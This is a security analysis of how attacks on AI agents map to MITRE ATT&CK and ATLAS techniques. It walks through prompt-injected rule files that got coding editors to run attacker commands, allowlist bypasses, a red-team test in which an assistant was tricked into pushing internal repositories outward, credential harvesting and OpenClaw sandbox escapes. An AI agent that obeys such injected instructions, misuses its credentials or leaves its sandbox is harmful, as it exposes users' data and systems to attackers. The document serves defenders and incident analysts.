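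When the flaw is in the harness, the attacker's code runs without any decision by the model, as in the OpenClaw token theft. T1190 fits if the attacker exploited something reachable from the internet, such as an exposed control server. T1203 fits flaws in programs on the user's machine. Liu and colleagues mention flaws in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot that let attackers run commands before the editor asked whether the user trusted the project. Opening a malicious project in such an editor is much like opening a malicious document in a vulnerable word processor, which is what T1203 was written for.

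Some attacks use a tool call only for the first step. In a chain that Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed from OpenClaw's security fixes, a tool call could name the server that the harness should connect to. If an attacker got their own address into that call, the harness sent its access token there. The attacker could then log in and rewrite the list of approved commands. The first step maps to AI Agent Tool Invocation in ATLAS, but T1059 doesn't apply until an interpreter runs a command.

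MITRE defines User Execution as an attacker relying on a user to take specific actions, such as opening a malicious file. Malicious Copy and Paste (T1204.004) covers attacks that persuade users to paste code into a command interpreter, often by presenting it as a fix for an error.

A malicious OpenClaw skill called yahoofinance used an agent to persuade users to run the attacker's code. Its instruction file listed an extra utility as a requirement for stock data. Suwansathit and colleagues describe how the agent passed the installation steps on to the user with the same authority as its normal instructions. Windows users were told to download and run a program, which fits Malicious File (T1204.002). Mac users were told to run an installation command in the terminal, which fits Malicious Copy and Paste. In both versions the user ran the code outside the harness, so none of OpenClaw's checks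 on commands applied.

T1204 is a less certain fit when injected text leads the agent to propose a harmful command and the user clicks "allow" on an approval prompt. The technique is reasonable because the attack relies on a user's action, but the user opens no file and pastes nothing, and none of the five sub-techniques describes a click on an approval prompt. An analyst can use the parent technique and add T1059 for the command. Training might prevent users from allowing a harmful command that the prompt shows in full, but a user who sees only a friendly summary has little chance of noticing the harm. Attackers can also wear down an agent's human reviewers by flooding them with actions that need their attention. ATLAS includes this under Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046), though the technique's evidence grade is only Feasible.

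**Tools other than a shell.** T1059 does not describe an agent that forwards a confidential file by email at an attacker's request, even though this may do more damage than running a command. The harness sends the email through the mail service's interface, and no interpreter runs the attacker's instructions. The action fits AI Agent Tool Invocation, which covers requests to connected applications, retrieval of sensitive data and use of tools that the attacker could not reach directly.

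In ATT&CK, the analyst has to classify the email by what it did. If it carried data out, the tactic is Exfiltration. 三村 (2026) reports in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* that version 20 also added a technique for data theft through AI agents. If the email tried to trick a colleague into revealing a password, a phishing technique fits better.

A tool's name doesn't always show which case applies. A file search tool may build a shell command, and if the harness carelessly inserts the model's text into that command, it can run something other than the intended search. Liu and colleagues found a flaw of this general type, command injection, in a popular open-source coding agent framework and contributed a fix. The flaw let attackers run arbitrary commands without the user's approval. MITRE also notes that an agent can trigger actions in an installed application by opening a special link,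 even if nobody gave the agent that application as a tool. The action may bypass the usual confirmation. An analyst should therefore check what the harness and operating system did with a tool call before deciding whether T1059 applies.

### Why command allowlists fail

Many harnesses try to control shell access with an allowlist, a list of commands that the agent may run without asking. OpenClaw's version compared each command with the list, looked up any earlier approvals and then ran the command or stopped it. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University examined how it failed as part of their study of 470 OpenClaw advisories.

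The allowlist judged a command by its text. This only works if the text reliably shows what the computer will do, and it often doesn't, because the same action can be written in many ways. Between 22 and 24 February 2026, OpenClaw's developers patched three bypasses as separate bugs. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to that one assumption:

- The allowlist and the shell split up the same text differently, so the shell could run a command that the allowlist had not noticed.
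- Some programs contain many smaller tools and choose among them when they start. Approval for one harmless-looking use could carry over to very different ones.
- The allowlist looked for forbidden options by their exact names, while the program also accepted other forms of those names.

A longer list of forbidden text would not solve this, since an attacker only needs one form that the list omits. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that the harness determine what a command will do before deciding whether to allow it, and refuse any command it cannot interpret with confidence. They also suggest starting approved programs directly, without a shell. This prevents the allowlist and the shell from interpreting a command differently, but it does not by itself deal with programs that contain other tools or accept several forms of an option. The harness would still need detailed information about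 each program it allows.

An allowlist can limit what a hijacked agent does, but it can't detect the hijacking. This is a larger problem than misreading commands, and reading them perfectly wouldn't solve it. When an injected instruction leads the model to take an allowed action, the policy check receives a legitimate tool call with no information about why the model made it.

Attackers can also get malicious commands to run without having the agent enter them in the terminal. Liu and colleagues tested this by telling a coding editor to write the commands into one of the project's source files. In 277 of 314 tests (88%), the file then contained the malicious pattern. Anyone who later ran the program would also run the attacker's commands, but the terminal would show only the familiar command that starts the project.

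In this attack, T1059 would be premature when the agent writes the file, because nothing has executed yet. Once the developer runs it, Python (T1059.006) and Malicious File (T1204.002) both apply, even though the developer didn't know the file was dangerous.

### The "Your AI, My Shell" experiment

In an experiment first published in September 2025, Liu and colleagues used ATT&CK to generate attacks instead of labelling them afterwards. They started from Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of small tests that security teams run to check whether their monitoring detects an attack. Each test has a description, a command and an ATT&CK technique. The researchers took the Linux tests, rewrote descriptions that sounded hostile and put each description in a template that presented it as a required first step for debugging. For example, a test about compressing stolen files became a plain request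 to compress a folder.

The resulting 314 payloads covered 70 techniques. Most described an action in words and left the agent to work out the command. The researchers hid each payload in a coding rule file, a set of instructions about style and structure that developers often download from the internet and give to their editor. They then asked the editor to refactor a project according to the rules.

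They tested two products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and set both to run commands without asking. With Cursor choosing its own model, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded across five projects in different languages and frameworks. On one TypeScript project they compared five configurations:

| Editor and model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
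| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both figures) |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The same Gemini model complied with attacks far more often in Cursor than in Copilot, where it ran only harmless commands in 44.9% of the tests. The difference suggests that the harness strongly affects whether an attack succeeds, but each test ran only once and both products are closed, so the researchers could not determine the cause.

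The wording of the payload also mattered. In a smaller trial with 20 payloads, removing the claim that the step was compulsory cut successes from 15 to zero or one. Successes stayed between 15 and 19 when the developer's request changed, so a developer can't avoid the attack by phrasing requests more carefully.

The success rates include any attack in which the editor ran a command that matched even a fairly small part of the expected one. The researchers checked 339 of their 2,826 results by hand and found that the automatic classification was right in 99.1% of them. They also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the intended action in full, so the success rates slightly overstate how many attacks were completed.

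An agent could complete a payload without doing any harm. One payload, which the study counts under Privilege Escalation, asked the agent to read the file of keys that control remote logins and write the same contents back, and most configurations did. A real attacker would have added their own key. An agent that overwrites this file on request might well have added that key too, but the test did not show that it would.

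All 314 payloads were designed to get a shell command run through the same kind of poisoned rule file. In ATT&CK terms, every success is an instance of T1059, and the other labels describe what the command was for. The 70 techniques therefore measure how much an attacker can do with an agent's shell, not how many separate weaknesses there are. A single effective barrier between the rule file and the shell would have stopped nearly all of them.

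The differences between tactics are also uncertain. Initial Access had the highest average success rate, 93.3%, but with only three payloads per project. Discovery's 91.1% is much more reliable because it is based on 56 payloads per project. Many Discovery payloads only request information about the machine, which probably makes them hard to distinguish from ordinary development work.

The tests also used products and models from mid-2025, with approval prompts switched off, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed against current editors or with the prompts on. The labelling problem exists whatever the success rate, because a single successful injection produces a command that looks like the agent's own work.

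### What to log

The four cases can leave the same trace on a machine, for example a shell that downloads a file. Telling them apart takes records from the harness as well as the operating system:

- Every new process, with its full command line and the process that started it. MITRE's *Behavioral Detection of Command and Scripting Interpreter Abuse* (2025) already relies on this kind of record for T1059.
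- Every tool call, with its arguments, its result and an identifier that links it to any process it started.
- The text that the model received before the call, with the source of each part.
- Every approval, with the exact text that the user saw, or a note that the settings allowed the command automatically.
- Every change to the harness's settings and allowlists, with the account that made it.

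If the harness starts a shell with no matching tool call, the analyst should suspect a flaw in the harness. If there is a matching call, the approval record shows whether a person allowed it, and the model's input shows whether outside text included a request for it. When the agent sends an email, it makes a tool call but usually starts no new shell, so a team that collects only process records will miss the email.

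The yahoofinance attack is the hardest to reconstruct. The user runs the command in their own terminal, so the process records attribute it to the user, and only the conversation shows the agent's part. A team that deletes conversations quickly would probably record the attack as ordinary User Execution and leave the malicious skill installed.

The harness needs to record the source of each piece of text separately, because the labels in a conversation can be misleading. For example, OpenClaw used to store messages from one agent to another as if the user had typed them. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the fix, which marks each such message as coming from another session. They propose a similar mark for every piece of text that enters the model's input, including tool results and skill files. The harness could then allow or block a tool call based partly on the source of the text.

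Such marks show where text came from, but they don't prove which text caused the tool call. If the model read a web page, two emails and a bug report before it ran a command, the analyst still has to compare their contents with what the command did. The logs also need to be stored where the agent can't write, since an attacker who controls its shell can otherwise delete them.

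## When does an agent's use of credentials count as Valid Accounts?

An agent's use of credentials counts as Valid Accounts (T1078) if an attacker obtained the credentials and used them, either directly or through an agent. The label fits poorly if the attacker only got an agent to misuse credentials that its organisation had given it. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) describes adversaries who "obtain and abuse credentials of existing accounts", but an attacker who hijacks an agent often abuses its credentials without obtaining them.

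The page lists four purposes for the technique: Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion. Defense Evasion is a name from before version 19. Its natural successor here is Stealth, which Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes as blending malicious activity into normal operations. An intruder who logs in as a real employee does this without disabling any defence. A mapping to version 20 should therefore use Stealth where an older one has Defense Evasion.

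The four sub-techniques sort accounts by where they exist:

- Default Accounts (T1078.001) come with a product, often with a password that many customers never change.
- Domain Accounts (T1078.002) belong to Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's users and computers.
- Local Accounts (T1078.003) exist on a single system or service.
- Cloud Accounts (T1078.004) exist with a cloud provider or an online application.

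MITRE's *Valid Accounts* entry for cloud accounts includes accounts used by services as well as people, so an account that a company creates for an agent is in scope. One of MITRE's examples already involves machine credentials. A group called TeamPCP took credentials associated with open-source security scanners and pushed malicious code to everything the scanners could reach.

Two other examples involve AI agents. In the breach of Mexican government infrastructure, the attacker had Claude Code log in to the victims' machines and services with compromised credentials. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers used harvested credentials to enter internal databases, logging systems and other services. In both cases the credentials came from the victims, so both halves of the definition apply. The Mexican case shows that T1078 doesn't require a person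 to enter the password.

The ATLAS counterpart, Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), has the same two parts, but MITRE explicitly includes API keys, the secret strings that programs present when they use a service. Agents mostly authenticate with such keys and with tokens. The entry describes the technique only as a route to Initial Access, though it adds that stolen credentials may give an attacker higher privileges, such as write access to AI models or data. However, ATLAS's own OpenClaw case study doesn't limit the technique to Initial Access.

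### The confused deputy

Suppose a prompt injection in a bug report makes a coding agent copy a company's private bug reports into a public one. The bug tracker accepts the requests because they carry the developer's valid token. The attacker never sees the token and couldn't use it later.

Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. The program has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority tricks the program into using it. In the classic example, a compiler (a program that translates source code) has permission to write to a computer's billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites it. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write to the file, but not which user it is writing for.

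ATLAS describes much the same situation without using the term. Its entry Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) says that agents may have access to tools and data that ordinary users can't reach directly, and adversaries may exploit this access to collect the data. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security consulting business Mandiant, warns that one poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent into an "unauthorized conduit" for exploring a network and moving through it.

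There is a reasonable case for using T1078 here. The attacker bypasses access controls, as an intruder with a valid account would. In the bug tracker, the requests look the same as they would if a thief had the token. The label also points defenders to the account's permissions, which determine how much damage a hijacked agent can do. Mappings made before ATT&CK version 20 may use T1078 only because ATT&CK had no prompt injection technique at the time.

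The argument against the Valid Accounts label is that it suggests the wrong remedies. MITRE lists eight mitigations for T1078, and six of them protect the credential or the login. Multi-factor authentication, stricter password rules, the removal of old login protocols and training about unexpected login prompts do nothing about an agent that has logged in correctly. Safer credential storage doesn't help if nobody stole the credentials, and rules against logins from unknown devices or addresses don't help if the agent connects from its usual place. Only the other two, which involve regular audits of accounts and their permissions, would limit the damage.

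An agent can even get around a rule that data may be accessed only from a company device. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026 edition) describes tests in which agents gave the testers data that should have required such a device, among other things the agents should not have been able to do.

Another of those tests shows why a password reset can be useless. The testers could edit another user's profile in an application by changing a user ID. They stored a malicious prompt in the profile, and the agent then emailed them private data every time that user logged in. After a password reset, the user's next genuine login would have triggered the theft again. The remedy was to delete the prompt and fix the permission check.

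Revoking a hijacked agent's token is still a sensible emergency measure, because it cuts the agent off. But the replacement token will be just as exposed until someone removes the malicious text or narrows the agent's permissions.

On balance, the case against counting an agent's use of its own credentials as Valid Accounts (T1078) is stronger, because an analyst can record the agent's account and permissions without claiming that anyone obtained a credential. A workable test is whether the organisation issued the credential to the person or agent that used it. If injected text makes an agent misuse its own token, the finding maps to a prompt injection technique and to the techniques that match what the agent then did. If the text tells the agent to find a colleague's password in the team's messages and log in with it, T1078 fits as well, even if the attacker never sees the password.

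The test also distinguishes an attacker's login from the agent's own. An attacker might steal an employee's password, log in to the company's chat assistant and ask it for confidential files. The attacker's login to the assistant counts as T1078, but the assistant's login to the file server does not, because the assistant used the credential it was given.

### Mandiant's repository test

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* reports that Mandiant's testers turned a company's internal assistant into a confused deputy. The assistant managed the company's code repositories and automated build and release systems. The testers convinced it that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. Because GitHub was on the list of approved domains, the assistant could clone sensitive internal repositories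 and push the copies to the testers' repository.

| Step | ATT&CK | ATLAS | Does T1078 fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testers prepared an outside GitHub account | Establish Accounts (T1585) | Establish Accounts (AML.T0021) | No, the account was their own |
| They told the assistant that this was an authorised test | Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct (AML.T0051.000) | No |
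| They gave it a token for the outside repository | Part of the injection | Part of the injection | No, they gave a credential and took none |
| The assistant cloned internal repositories | Data from Information Repositories: Code Repositories (T1213.003) | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001) | Debatable, since it used its own access |
| It pushed the copies to the outside account | Exfiltration to Code Repository (T1567.001) | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | No, it used the testers' token |

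The first row is partly an inference, since the testers may have used an account they already had. The second is correct only if the testers typed their claim to the assistant themselves; otherwise T1698, the indirect form, would apply. For the last row, an analyst could also consider the technique that ATT&CK added in version 20 for data theft through AI agents.

The only known credential transfer was from the testers to the assistant. The collection technique describes the cloning better than T1078 does, because the company had issued the assistant the access it used. The cloning is the only step that resembles T1078, since the assistant used real access against the company's interests.

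Help Net Security does not explain how the testers reached an internal assistant. If they used an employee's stolen account, T1078 would apply to that login. This is plausible because Jurgen Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting business, described similar tests in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns* (2026). In several of them, the testers deceived people to get in, then had the company's own authorised AI do the rest, including the data theft. Labelling the whole chain "Valid Accounts" would hide the difference between gaining access and using the AI.

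The approved-domain rule failed because the company's repositories and the testers' were on the same domain. A rule that allowed pushes only to the company's GitHub accounts would have stopped the last step. Monitoring might also have caught it. Mandiant recommends watching for illogical sequences of tool calls, such as an agent reading a database and immediately calling an outside service. An internal clone followed by an outside push is much the same pattern.

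### How attackers obtain credentials in the first place

An agent can also be the means of stealing a credential. The theft then belongs under the tactic Credential Access, and T1078 describes a separate, later action. MITRE has several ATLAS entries for the theft, which differ mainly in where the credential was:

| Where the attacker found the credential | ATLAS | Nearest ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|
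| Files, command histories or environment variables on a compromised machine | Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055) | Unsecured Credentials (T1552) |
| The agent's configuration | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083) | Unsecured Credentials (T1552) |
| Documents, messages or code that the agent's tools can reach | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) | Unsecured Credentials (T1552) |
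| A retrieval database | RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082) | Unsecured Credentials (T1552) |
| The memory or caches of a compromised machine | OS Credential Dumping (AML.T0090) | OS Credential Dumping (T1003) |
| Anywhere, if the attacker used a software flaw to get it | Exploitation for Credential Access (AML.T0106) | Exploitation for Credential Access (T1212) |

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the harness searches a database of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. Passwords get into these databases when someone indexes internal documents without noticing that they contain credentials. An attacker who can question the agent can then ask for the passwords.

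The ATLAS entries for credentials in configuration, tools and retrieval databases have no link to ATT&CK, so mapping them to T1552 is the analyst's choice. Using T1552 for all three hides differences in how attackers get the credentials and how to prevent it. An attacker can often read a configuration file without involving the model, and the remedy is to move the keys into a secret manager, which many teams skip for convenience. Harvesting through tools or a retrieval database usually means getting the model to search, so the remedy also includes restricting what the agent can read. ATLAS grades all three as Demonstrated and Unsecured Credentials as Realized.

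Automatic translation is risky even where a link exists. In the July 2026 data, AML.T0106 (Exploitation for Credential Access) links to T1211, which is ATT&CK's number for Exploitation for Defense Evasion. This looks like a mistake, since ATT&CK's number for Exploitation for Credential Access is T1212.

One of Mandiant's tests involved a theft of this last kind. A chatbot used a tool with a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests the attacker chooses. The testers used the flaw to recover the API key that the agent used to look up service tickets. Unlike in the repository test, they could use this credential without the agent. The recovery maps to T1212, and a direct login to the ticket service with the key would map to T1078. In this case, replacing the key would lock the attacker out, though the flaw would still need repair.

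Criminals steal credentials of this kind too. The group UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, uses malware to take tokens from the memory of GitHub's automated build machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). It uses the tokens to publish altered software packages that pass automated trust checks. It also collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

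Some attackers have used their own agents to automate the harvesting. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found an exposed server with agent instruction files and an OpenClaw directory. The server soon became a dashboard for managing more than 23,800 harvested secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services.

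A collection of stolen keys supports Credential Access but not, by itself, T1078, which requires someone to use the keys. The dashboard also validated its secrets, though, which normally means making a request with each key. MITRE's examples for T1078 include a group that tested compromised credentials before doing anything malicious with them, so there is precedent for counting a successful check as T1078.

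A stolen token may fit Use Alternate Authentication Material (T1550), which has a sub-technique for application access tokens (T1550.001), instead of Valid Accounts (T1078). Its ATLAS counterpart covers tokens that let an attacker skip the normal login, while AML.T0012 counts API keys as account credentials. The two are hard to tell apart for API keys, because a program that presents a key has no other login to skip. T1550.001 fits a token that a service issued after someone logged in better, while T1078 is the better fit for a password or long-lived key. Without one rule for API keys, a team that counts techniques will record the same kind of theft under both.

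### Whose name is in the log?

When a company finds suspicious activity on one of its systems, the first evidence is often an account name in that system's log. What the name reveals depends on how the company has set up the agent's identity:

| Account in the log | Who or what may have acted | Evidence that would point to T1078 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | The user, the user's agent, or a thief with the user's credential | The user didn't do it and the agent's records contain no matching tool call |
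| The agent's own | The agent, or a thief with its credential | The agent's records contain no matching tool call |
| A service account that several programs share | Any of the programs, or a thief | None of the programs' records match |
| The agent's, with a note of the user it acted for | The agent on that user's behalf, or a thief with the delegated token | The agent's records contain no matching tool call |

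A log with only the user's name fits three different findings, so an analyst who relies on it could accuse an employee of something a hijacked agent did. A shared service account is worse, since the analyst may not know which agent to investigate. Delegation that records both the agent and the user gives the best starting point, because it leads the analyst directly to the right conversation and tool calls.

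A matching tool call shows that the request came through the agent, but not why. A request without a matching tool call may still have come through the agent, because one shell command can start a script that sends hundreds of requests with the agent's token. The sandbox's process records should show such a script.

Checking for unfamiliar network addresses is less useful than it used to be. Help Net Security describes a campaign in which an attacker ran a team of AI agents from a victim's cloud infrastructure and collected thousands of other organisations' credentials in under six hours. The traffic came from legitimate addresses, so such a check could have missed it.

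In May 2026, the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The risks it covers include privilege compromise, scope creep, identity spoofing and agent impersonation, according to National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026). An attacker who impersonates an agent with its real token is using Valid Accounts (T1078), but an agent's permissions can grow beyond its task without an attacker. The guidance also recommends continuous monitoring and auditing so that organisations can trace what an agent did, which requires logs that identify the agent.

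Three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA) published a second document in October. It covers incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable AI agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga criticises the document for naming four layers to monitor (model, harness, host and network) but not identity. By identity, the executive means the accounts, tokens and access grants through which an agent acts on other systems.

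The criticism is sound as far as mapping goes. Records from the model and harness can show that an agent made a request, but a thief who uses the agent's token from elsewhere leaves no trace in them. The receiving system's log covers both cases, and the agent normally can't edit it. TechRadar's contributor recommends treating that log as evidence and the agent's own account as a claim. Each agent should also have its own short-lived credential with limited permissions, which an administrator can revoke without cutting off anyone else.

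The same article recommends keeping these logs for longer than the usual 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach by one of its agents 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. By then, a company with 90-day logs may not be able to tell which account the agent used or whether its token is still valid.

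## When does leaving the sandbox count as Escape to Host?

Escape to Host (T1611) applies when an attacker gets from a sandbox to the host machine running it. Reports about agents often use "sandbox escape" more loosely, for almost any case where an agent affects something its operators thought was out of reach, such as a website or another company's server. Many of those cases fall under a different ATT&CK technique.

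### What a container isolates

A container is a group of programs that run on the host but have their own files, list of running programs and network connections. A coding agent in a container can delete every file it has access to without affecting the developer's photographs on the host.

However, all containers on a machine share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs make system calls, which are requests to the kernel, to open a file, start another program or send data. MITRE's *TID-207*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, lists several ways out of a container: flaws in the system calls, flaws in the functions that manage containers, excessive permissions on shared resources, and other misconfigurations. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it shares less with the host, but the hypervisor that runs it can also have flaws.

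A container's strength depends partly on its settings, including which host folders it can access, which network it joins and which system calls it can make. Whoever starts the container chooses these settings, and the container software generally allows choices that remove most of the protection.

### The definition in ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE's *Escape to Host* (2021) defines T1611 as breaking out of a container or virtualized environment to gain access to the underlying host. ATT&CK lists it under Privilege Escalation, the tactic for gaining higher-level permissions, and the permissions that matter here are those on the host. Commands in a container often run as root, but a well-confined root user can't read the developer's files. An attacker who escapes to an ordinary user account on the host therefore gains more access, even though that account ranks below root.

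Most of MITRE's examples of Escape to Host (T1611) involve no flaw in the container software. The five it lists are a mix of malware, tools and hacking groups. Three of them (Doki, Peirates and TeamTNT) used containers that mounted the host's files, making a host folder visible inside the container. TeamTNT deployed such containers itself, so an attacker doesn't have to start inside a container for T1611 to apply.

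The ATLAS version, Escape to Host (AML.T0105), dates from 30 January 2026 and links to T1611. MITRE repeats the ATT&CK definition and adds an example for agents. An attacker who changes an agent's configuration to disable safety features or user confirmations could make the agent's tools run on the host instead of in the sandbox.

The ATLAS example combines disabling a confirmation with moving execution to the host, which an analyst should treat as separate changes. Disabling a confirmation removes a check but doesn't move anything out of the sandbox. The OpenClaw token theft (CVE-2026-25253) involved both changes, but only moving execution to the host led to an escape.

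### Four situations

A practical test for Escape to Host has two conditions. First, a container or virtual machine confined the agent's commands, or the attacker created one as a route to the host. Second, the attacker ran, read or changed something on the host beyond what the owner meant to allow.

| Situation | Is it Escape to Host? | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker exploits a flaw in the sandbox software | Yes, once the attacker reaches the host | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068) |
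| The container received host files or extra privileges at set-up | Yes, once the attacker uses them to go beyond what the owner intended | The unsafe setting, as a weakness |
| A changed setting moves execution to the host | Yes, if the sandbox was on and something then ran on the host | Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) |
| The agent never had a sandbox | No | The injection and the command, plus Local AI Agent (AML.T0112.000) in ATLAS |

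Exploiting **a flaw in the sandbox software** is the least disputed case of Escape to Host. The security company Cyera found a chain of four vulnerabilities, called Claw Chain, that breaks out of OpenClaw's OpenShell sandbox. The most severe, CVE-2026-44112, has a CVSS score of 9.6, according to IANS's *'Claw Chain' Attack Turns OpenClaw Sandbox Into Launchpad for Full Compromise* (2026). It is a race condition that lets an attacker change something after the sandbox checks it but before the sandbox uses it. The attacker could modify configuration files, plant backdoors and potentially gain lasting control of the system.

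T1068 (Exploitation for Privilege Escalation) describes the method and T1611 (Escape to Host) describes the result, so both labels are useful. MITRE notes that attackers may use the first to achieve the second. IANS concludes more broadly that agent sandboxes are not a reliable security boundary. Flaws in one product can't establish that for all sandboxes, but they show why a sandbox shouldn't be the only barrier between an agent and valuable data.

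**Access granted at set-up.** Suppose an administrator starts an agent's container with the host's whole disk mounted to make a task easier. An attacker who hijacks the agent can then change the host's files without exploiting any software flaw. ATT&CK's examples of Doki, Peirates and TeamTNT support mapping this attack to T1611. The unsafe container is only a weakness until someone uses that access.

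Some mounts are deliberate, such as the project folder that a coding agent usually needs. Editing files there is the agent's job, even if an attacker's text prompted the edit. If the agent plants malicious code there and the developer later runs it outside the container, the attacker reaches the host through the developer's action, so Malicious File (T1204.002) fits better than Escape to Host.

**A setting that moves execution to the host.** The OpenClaw token theft is the standard example and the hardest of the four to classify. The attacker was never inside the container, and the harness stopped using the sandbox, which still worked. A defender who sees T1611 might waste time looking for a flaw in Docker, the container software that OpenClaw uses.

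Even so, the reasons to count it are stronger. Commands that the sandbox should have confined ran on the host, which is the result T1611 describes. TeamTNT's containers are a precedent for attackers who start outside. The ATLAS example matches the case almost exactly, and MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw also describes the attacker as escaping the sandbox. An analyst can prevent the misunderstanding by naming the cause next to the technique, for example "T1611, through a changed execution setting".

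Suwansathit and colleagues note that when OpenClaw's optional sandbox is off, tool calls run directly in the host's shell, with full access to the host's files and processes. If injected text makes such an agent run a command, the attacker reaches the host in one step because there is no boundary to cross. The ATT&CK labels are T1698 and T1059, the same as for any injected command.

ATLAS has a more specific entry, Local AI Agent (AML.T0112.000), under the technique Machine Compromise. MITRE describes attackers who take control of an agent running on the host and so gain the agent's access. That access may be broad, but the agent's account limits it. If the attacker then becomes an administrator, that counts separately as privilege escalation.

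An agent running without a sandbox can do as much damage as one that escapes, or more, so a finding is not less serious just because T1611 doesn't apply. A team that counts only escapes will miss its unsandboxed agents, which have the least protection.

### Changes to an agent's configuration

Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) covers changing a setting, whether or not an escape follows. MITRE includes changes to the system prompt, knowledge sources, security controls and the settings of connected tools. These changes outlast a single session and affect every agent that shares the configuration.

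It is the right ATLAS label, without AML.T0105, in several common cases. An attacker may turn off the approval prompt while commands still run in the container, or change the execution setting but lose access before any command runs. The agent may also have had no sandbox, in which case changing a security setting only made an already exposed machine easier to use.

AML.T0081 has no link to ATT&CK. Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), the label for OpenClaw's approval prompt, also fits other changes that disable a protection. It fits less well when the attacker rewrites the system prompt or replaces a knowledge source, because neither is a defence. An analyst who reports only in ATT&CK terms should describe those changes in words.

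### How OpenClaw's sandbox depended on its settings

OpenClaw presented its Docker sandbox as a core security guarantee. Suwansathit and colleagues studied OpenClaw's advisories and found that the guarantee came from Docker's default settings, and that OpenClaw did nothing to enforce it.

When the harness needed a container, it read a set of sandbox options: which host folders to mount, which network to join and which security profiles to apply. It turned each option into a Docker instruction without checking it. The code relied on these options always coming from a trusted operator, but they could also come from agent-controlled data, so an agent's tool calls could influence the limits of its own sandbox. The researchers mention three routes: a malicious plugin, a tampered configuration file, and an agent session that could write to the stored configuration.

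The dangerous options weaken the container in different ways:

- A mounted system folder exposes the host's own files.
- A mounted control socket, the channel through which programs give Docker orders, gives the agent power over Docker itself. Docker can start new containers with any privileges, so this amounts to control of the host.
- The host network setting removes the separation between the container's network and the host's.
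- An "unconfined" security profile turns off the kernel's filter on system calls (seccomp) or its limits on what a program may access (AppArmor).

The first two options can be enough on their own to escape to the host. The last two mostly remove obstacles, and the attacker usually needs another step before T1611 applies. OpenClaw's own test for this code used the control socket as a sample mount and expected the harness to pass it on, so its exposure was not an obscure oversight.

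The same code could produce a reasonably isolated container with the default settings. Mondoo's *CVE 2026 27002* describes what appears to be the same flaw and lists the default network as "none". Two users of the same OpenClaw version could therefore have had very different protection, and an analyst can't determine from an advisory alone which of them an attacker could have reached.

The repair added a module that rejects mounts of listed system folders and the control socket, including mounts of a parent folder that would expose them. According to Mondoo, version 2026.2.15 also rejects host networking and unconfined profiles, rechecks the options when it builds the instruction to Docker, and warns about dangerous settings in its security audit.

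This is a large improvement, but it is still a denylist, and the published list omits ordinary users' home folders, where developers often keep credentials. An allowlist of folders would be safer. The sandbox options also belong somewhere that neither the agent nor its plugins can write to.

Other findings about the same boundary don't involve an escape. Suwansathit and colleagues also put an unprotected remote-desktop service in this group. Anyone who could reach it over the network could see and control the sandbox's screen. An attacker who does this enters the sandbox rather than escaping it, so External Remote Services (T1133) fits better. Mapping the whole group to T1611 would overcount escapes.

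### Sandboxes inside sandboxes

An agent may have several boundaries around it, and a report should specify which one the attacker crossed. For example, a browser confines web pages in its own sandbox. If the browser runs in a container inside a virtual machine, an attacker must cross three boundaries to reach the physical machine. For T1611, the host is whatever lies directly beneath the container or virtual machine, so leaving the container and then the virtual machine would count as two escapes, but leaving the browser's sandbox would not count.

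Mondoo's *CVE 2026 32046* describes OpenClaw running the Chromium browser in a container with the browser's own sandbox switched off. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the part of Chromium that displays pages could run code "without requiring a sandbox escape". The description places that code on "the host system", but the record's severity score is based on no effect beyond the vulnerable system. If "host" here only means the container around the browser, T1611 doesn't apply. The record supports code execution through a browser flaw, but an analyst would need more evidence to add T1611.

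### Connections that are not escapes

Most sandboxes need some connection to the outside. An agent in a container may call a language model over the internet, download software packages or query a company database. Data that leaves through such a connection hasn't crossed the boundary between container and host, because the agent's programs remain in the container with no more access to the host than before.

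In the repository test that Help Net Security describes, the assistant sent internal code out through an approved domain. Nothing suggests that it gained access to the machine it ran on, so the last step counts as exfiltration rather than Escape to Host.

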